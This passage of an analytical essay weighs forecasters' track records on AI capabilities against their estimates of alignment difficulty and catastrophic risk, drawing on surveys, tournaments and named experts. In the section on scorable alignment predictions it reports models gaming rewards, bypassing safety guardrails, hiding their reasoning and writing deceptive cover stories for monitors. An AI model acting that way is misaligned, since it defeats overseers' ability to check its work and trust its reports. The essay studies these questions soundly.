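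Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events have moved more slowly than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. Anyone who reacted to the surveys' overly slow forecasts by adopting the scenario's dates would therefore have overcorrected, though by less than the surveys' original error.

The right correction also depends on the subject. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of task their AI systems could complete in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100 for both. The comparison is harsh, since METR's tasks are well defined and a company's daily work is messy, but it is a good reason not to apply a correction learned from benchmarks to real jobs. Nardo makes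 a similar point about politics and culture, where the methods that worked for forecasting capabilities often can't be used.

A cautious reader can apply part of the correction. If r is the ratio of actual to expected waits in the past, then

adjusted wait = forecast wait × r^k

where k runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). With r at 0.5 and k at 0.5, ten years becomes about seven. The value of k should be low when r comes from a few correlated questions, and it should fall further if the group has seen its mistakes and responded to them.

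### AI systems as forecasters

Readers may soon get most of their forecasts from AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system at the time, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time.

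ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, and the institute takes "market" questions from sites where people bet on or predict events. AI had caught up with superforecasters on the dataset questions by May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, though the difference is too small to show that it is better.

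Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to almost every part of this comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. They worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be forecast from sports statistics. The systems may also be copying market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

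Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and planned a new round for the autumn. The objection about copying is also serious, because a system that repeats the market price can match the market without adding anything to it.

The Metaculus contests avoid both problems, because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Good Judgment cited the contests as evidence that humans still led by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

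| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. Individual Pros still did better than individual bots, taking the top four places in the summer, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such placings to exhibition matches, although he works with a company that makes one of the agents.

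These results justify giving the best AI systems about as much weight as superforecasters on ordinary questions. They don't show that the systems can forecast AI progress. AI was only one of the 17 categories in Metaculus's 297 spring questions, all of which resolved within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Alexander writes that both groups have underestimated AI every year, though some of the experts he spoke to don't think forecasting AI is a special problem.

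One 5% event proves little, but there are two reasons to expect AI forecasters to repeat the superforecasters' mistake. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. And a system that relies on human forecasts will be biased on the same subjects they are.

Forecasting skill has failed to carry over from one kind of question to another before. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The institute is now testing them on a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody can replay AI progress that way, so to learn whether AI systems can forecast it, researchers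 will have to record the systems' answers to a fixed list of AI questions and wait for the outcomes.

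## Whose opinion on alignment difficulty deserves weight

Nobody has a track record of predicting how hard it is to align an AI system so capable that failure would be catastrophic, because no such system has been built yet. People still have to decide whom to believe about it, and there is little evidence that those who were right about capabilities are more likely to be right about alignment.

Experts also seldom put a number on alignment difficulty itself. They usually give the chance of a catastrophe, which is roughly a product:

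chance of catastrophe = chance that very advanced AI is built × chance that it is misaligned if built × chance that misalignment ends in catastrophe

Suppose two people agree that very advanced AI would be misaligned half the time, and that a third of those cases would end in catastrophe. One gives a 90% chance that such AI arrives this century and the other gives 6%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 15% and 1%, although they agree about alignment.

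### The range of expert estimates

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how high-level machine intelligence would turn out, assuming it would exist. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% a year earlier.

The survey also summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI will do exactly what people tell it to, which may not be what they want. Of those asked, 57% called this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, though most did not think it more valuable to work on today. On another question, about 55% said that people's worries about AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

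These estimates are rough. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A different group gave a 10% chance of the same outcome being caused by humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked.

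In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median domain expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

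Well-known individuals disagree even more. Several of the numbers below come second-hand from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Over 95% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (2026) | 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher (2026) | About 50%, no date |
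| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher (2023) | 46% that humanity irreversibly ruins its future soon after building powerful AI |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% within a decade |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers (2023) | About 1% for an AI takeover |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% |

The numbers in the column are for different events, so they don't rank opinions about alignment. Readers can learn more from the arguments behind them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope argue that AI is far easier to shape than a person because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside it, which nobody can do to a human brain.

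Christiano for years expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

The public argument began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to worry more, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading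 AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Even these insiders disagreed about how hard the problem was, with some thinking it could be fixed and others wanting the companies to stop training new models.

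Experts outside the companies sound calmer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years. A person can expect a positive overall effect and still see a 10% chance of disaster, so the two sets of answers conflict less than they seem.

### What the less worried experts had read

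People may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

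This makes their lack of worry weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The safety researchers knew slightly less about standard machine learning. There were only about ten of them, and Field had reached most of them through a single fellowship programme.

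The groups in his survey did differ on one question about capabilities. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, while academics gave it 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Progress since then has favoured the safety researchers. They also disagreed most strongly that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", scoring it 1.29 against the academics' 2.93. The 2022 tournament could partly test whether their success on the first statement is a reason to believe them on the second.

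### Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run risk estimates to trust. It sorted participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the quarters' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

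The accuracy score covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so accuracy on AI alone could still be related to views on AI risk. The two groups' medians are slight evidence of this, since the domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to what AI later achieved and, by a factor of about eight, to AI-caused extinction. But that is a single comparison between two groups, and the experts also expected too much of climate technology. A general tendency to expect large changes would explain all three results.

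Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Suppose a worried and an unworried forecaster both give 30% to some benchmark result. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 whatever happens, so even a thousand such questions would not help a reader judge which of them is right about extinction. The worried participants also expected other people's long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were, which is a small failure of judgement on the subject in dispute.

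Readers can use a forecaster's record on AI capabilities to correct one part of a risk estimate, the chance that very advanced AI arrives. The tournament's superforecasters raised their extinction estimate from 0.38% to over 1.5% when the organisers asked them to assume that such AI would exist by 2070. A reader who now thinks such AI is likely by 2070 should start from the higher figure. The superforecasters' poor record of predicting benchmark results gives no comparable reason to adjust their view of what would happen after it arrived.

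### What could carry over from capabilities to alignment

Some skills should be useful on both subjects. A person who revises their views when surprised, and who claims 70% confidence only when it is warranted, will do so on any subject. A sound understanding of the technology should help too. Someone who understood early that rewards shape a model's behaviour could have predicted that AI would improve fastest where answers are easy to check, and that it would learn to exploit faulty checks.

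The other reasons some people forecast AI well won't carry over to judging alignment difficulty. Kokotajlo and the respondents to the AI Digest survey did well largely by extending measured trends, and there is no comparable data on how reliably people can control systems smarter than themselves. The outcome also depends on what companies and governments do, and the safety community's forecasts have been weakest in that area.

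Some forecasters may also be quick to believe dramatic claims, a trait that produces both hits and errors. Suppose half of forecasters are open and half are discerning. Open forecasters accept 80% of true dramatic claims and 60% of false ones, while discerning forecasters accept 60% of true ones and 10% of false ones. A forecaster of unknown kind warns that alignment is extremely hard. The table shows how the likelihood ratio in favour of the warning depends on the forecaster's record.

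| Forecaster's record on earlier dramatic claims | Likelihood ratio of the warning |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 2.0 |
| Accepted one that proved true | 1.9 |
| Accepted a true one and rejected a false one | 2.4 |
| Accepted a true one and a false one | 1.4 |

In this example, being right about a dramatic claim makes a forecaster's next warning slightly less informative, because forecasters who are open to dramatic claims are over-represented among those who were right. That result depends on the invented percentages. If discerning forecasters had accepted 90% of true claims, being right would have counted in a forecaster's favour. But with any plausible numbers, it helps to know which false alarms a person rejected. Someone who foresaw the rise of language models and also doubted that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020 deserves more trust than someone who believed in both.

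### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the case that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2022 he began to write as if it almost certainly would. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

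His clearest example concerns nanotechnology, or building machines atom by atom. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected it to become transformative by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky was about twenty then, so the example may be unfair, but he helped found an institute partly because of that belief. In 2001 he also forecast self-improving AI, assuming that his own small team would build it, and the forecast failed.

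Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson bears more directly on AI. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights that would let a program rewrite itself and quickly overtake the world, without much computing power. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated content mattered more. Events since then have supported Hanson on that point, although he also praised Cyc, a project to write out common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky expected AI to be enormously important but misjudged what would drive it. That mistake matters because an understanding of the technology is one of the few things that could carry over to alignment.

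Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the examples because they were bad and that a full review would be more favorable. He later conceded that he had done little to defend his conclusion about how much to defer.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered in the comments that a mixed record is the price of breaking new ground. People without embarrassing misses on AI risk have mostly never made a large claim about it. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and then give his general picture a good deal of weight, because deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Ngo gave an example. Suppose a project is worth funding only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Ngo thinks 10% likely and Yudkowsky 90%. Halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and give it 30% of the weight:

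0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.205

The project looks about twice as good as it did on Ngo's view alone, which is a modest change for someone choosing among grants.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the exact probability matters enormously for many decisions. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000 if the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, but in more than half of them if the chance is below 50%. A funder choosing between biosecurity and AI needs to know which figure is closer.

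Ngo and Garfinkel are mostly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to study his arguments but a poor reason to adopt his probability estimate. Anyone who ignored those arguments in 2010 missed a subject that governments now work on. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and did not claim a better track record than Yudkowsky's.

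### Alignment predictions that can be scored

A few predictions about alignment can already be partly checked, and the results are better evidence than any forecaster's record on benchmarks. Taken literally, Russell's argument implies that an advanced AI will carry out an instruction in a way its user never wanted. But people give language models loose, badly worded requests and usually get something close to what they meant. AI agents could hardly be writing most of a company's code otherwise. This favours the optimists, though it counts less against Yudkowsky than critics suppose, because he says he always expected a powerful AI to understand what people want and doubted only that it would care. But anyone who thought the hard part would be conveying human intentions to a machine was wrong.

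Russell's argument is much stronger for training. Developers use a reward to tell a model what they want, such as a point for each test passed, and the model can earn the point by cheating. Mills reports that more capable models have become better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails when this raises the score. Her sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

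These claims come from anonymous employees, and outsiders can't examine the models, but published work is consistent with them. In an experiment OpenAI reported in March 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and often went on cheating.

The evidence on deception counts heavily against some views but barely separates others. Suppose that in 2020 a pessimist had given a 90% chance that models would hide their reasoning by 2026, a moderate 60% and an optimist 20%. Seeing models do this favors the pessimist over the optimist by a likelihood ratio of 4.5, but over the moderate by only 1.5. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both have expected deceptive models. They disagreed about whether researchers could find and fix such problems in time, and a model caught deceiving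 its monitors is compatible with either answer. Optimists can add that present systems have not caused a catastrophe. Even Hubinger says the danger he fears does not come from current models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

Readers will be able to score some of the 2023 survey's predictions later. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds, and Mills' report suggests that the doubters are on course to be right. The survey also listed traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which they already do. Taking actions to gain power was the only listed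 trait to which the median respondent gave less than even odds.

To separate Christiano's earlier view from Yudkowsky's, forecasters would need questions about whether safety methods keep working as models improve. For example, if a monitor catches 95% of cheating by this year's best model, what share of cheating by next year's best model will it catch? Researchers could score the answers within a year. People who got several such questions right would have a track record on alignment itself.

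### Whether risk estimates should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, but there are none for AI-caused extinction. A forecaster can also derive one from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, or in their words "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a democratic government owes people a better explanation when it restricts their freedom.

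The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees that data is lacking. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk estimate, but that estimate would apply to today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record would not make the estimates credible. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. The figure is so large partly because their calculation has the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. That is still far more than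 anyone will ever answer, so their point holds for disputes between 1% and one in a million. It is weaker for a dispute between 5% and 50%, where a record of calibration on ordinary questions is at least relevant. Their objection that nothing in the past resembles the event applies to both disputes.

They suspect the estimates are too high as well. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for saying 0% about something that happens is unlimited, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to round up.

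The best reply is that a government that ignores the numbers still has to judge the risk, even if it decides not to act. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, observed that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restrictive policies were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but a person who can't estimate the risk can't be confident of that either.

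Officials often need to know only whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, and its drawbacks are as bad as an extra 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%. It is therefore worth having at the median estimates of the surveyed researchers (5%) and the tournament's experts (3%), but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can prove which group to believe, but an official can see that the decision depends on that choice and look for rules whose drawbacks are small enough to make them worth having even at 0.38%.

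### Warnings that change the outcome, and who gains from them

A successful warning can make its author look wrong. Marcus Williams' 70% forecast applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If his warning helps cause a slowdown and nobody dies, a careless reader will count the forecast as a miss, even though its condition was never met. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. Survival could therefore mean either that alignment was easy or that frightened people worked hard on it.

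People who warn about a danger can also bring it closer. The blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people worried about AI helped create the systems they feared. Christiano and Amodei helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a way to align AI. It became a large part of what made chatbots useful and appealing to the public. Early work on scaling laws made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. henryaj admits that others might have done all this a little later. Still, someone who is right about a danger may give bad advice about what to do, so a reader should weigh the forecast and the advice separately.

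Critics of the companies see a commercial motive in the warnings. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would hold back its competitors, and LeCun has argued much the same. Marcus said the companies' talk of slowing down looked like marketing before their share sales, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). This is a fair reason to discount a chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful. It explains Hubinger's statement less well, because saying "our company has no plan for this" seems unlikely to attract investors, and it hardly applies to Coxon, who gave up his job.

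Employees have other biases. People who join a safety team usually believed in the danger beforehand, so their agreement is partly a selection effect. Senior staff know more about unreleased models, but they have also spent longer among colleagues who share their fears. TechSpot reports that Coxon said Anthropic's staff feel they must build the technology because nobody else would act responsibly. Someone who believes this can rate the danger very high and still keep working there, so staying in the job is poor evidence that they are insincere.

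Outsiders have interests too. Safety organisations depend on donors who think the problem is serious, and LeCun promotes a rival approach to AI. A statement is most informative when it could not have been predicted from the person's interests and earlier views. Yudkowsky would probably have issued a warning in 2026 whatever the evidence, so a warning from him tells us little. Christiano had expected people to make AI safe, so his alarm should count for more, even though he announced it while joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

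### Weighing three advisers

Suppose a minister has three advisers.

- Ines is a prize-winning professor of machine learning. Her dated forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 have mostly been too slow.
- Tom is a writer with no degree. His capability forecasts have been excellent, but he has also predicted two technological disasters that never came.
- Mei studies alignment at an AI company and owns shares in it. Her capability forecasts are fairly good, and she has correctly predicted how several new models would behave in safety tests.

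The minister first asks whether AI will pass a certain engineering benchmark by the end of next year. Ines says 30%, Tom 80% and Mei 65%. After allowing for correlated questions, the minister judges that their track records on capability questions favour Tom over Ines by 4 to 1 and Mei over Ines by 2 to 1. If the minister had no preference beforehand, Ines gets a weight of 1/7, Tom 4/7 and Mei 2/7. Ines's prize adds no weight, because her track record already reflects how much her knowledge helps her forecast.

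The minister then asks how likely a catastrophic loss of control would be if a company used today's methods to build AI that could outperform all human researchers. Ines says 1%, Tom 90% and Mei 20%. Capability records should count for much less here, so the minister raises each ratio to the power of a quarter, which shrinks Tom's from 4 to 1.4 and Mei's from 2 to 1.2. Tom's two false alarms suggest that he accepts dramatic claims too easily, so the minister multiplies his ratio by 0.7. The minister doubles Mei's ratio because she has made successful predictions about safety tests. Her shares could bias her in either direction, so the minister doesn't adjust her ratio for them but asks her for evidence that others can check.

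| | Ines | Tom | Mei | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the capability question | 14% | 57% | 29% | 69% |
| Weight on the alignment question | 23% | 23% | 54% | 32% |

If the minister had reused the capability weights for the alignment question, the answer would have been 57% instead of 32%. Nearly all of the difference would have come from Tom's skill with benchmarks.

The adjustments for the alignment question are guesses, and another careful person could defend a combined figure of 20% or 40%. Tom's 90% contributes about 21 of the combined figure's 32 points, so the minister would learn more from examining his argument than from refining anybody's weight. Ines could be the best person to help, because if Tom's case depends on a claim about how training works, she may be able to say whether it is true. Her slow forecasts are no reason to doubt her on that.
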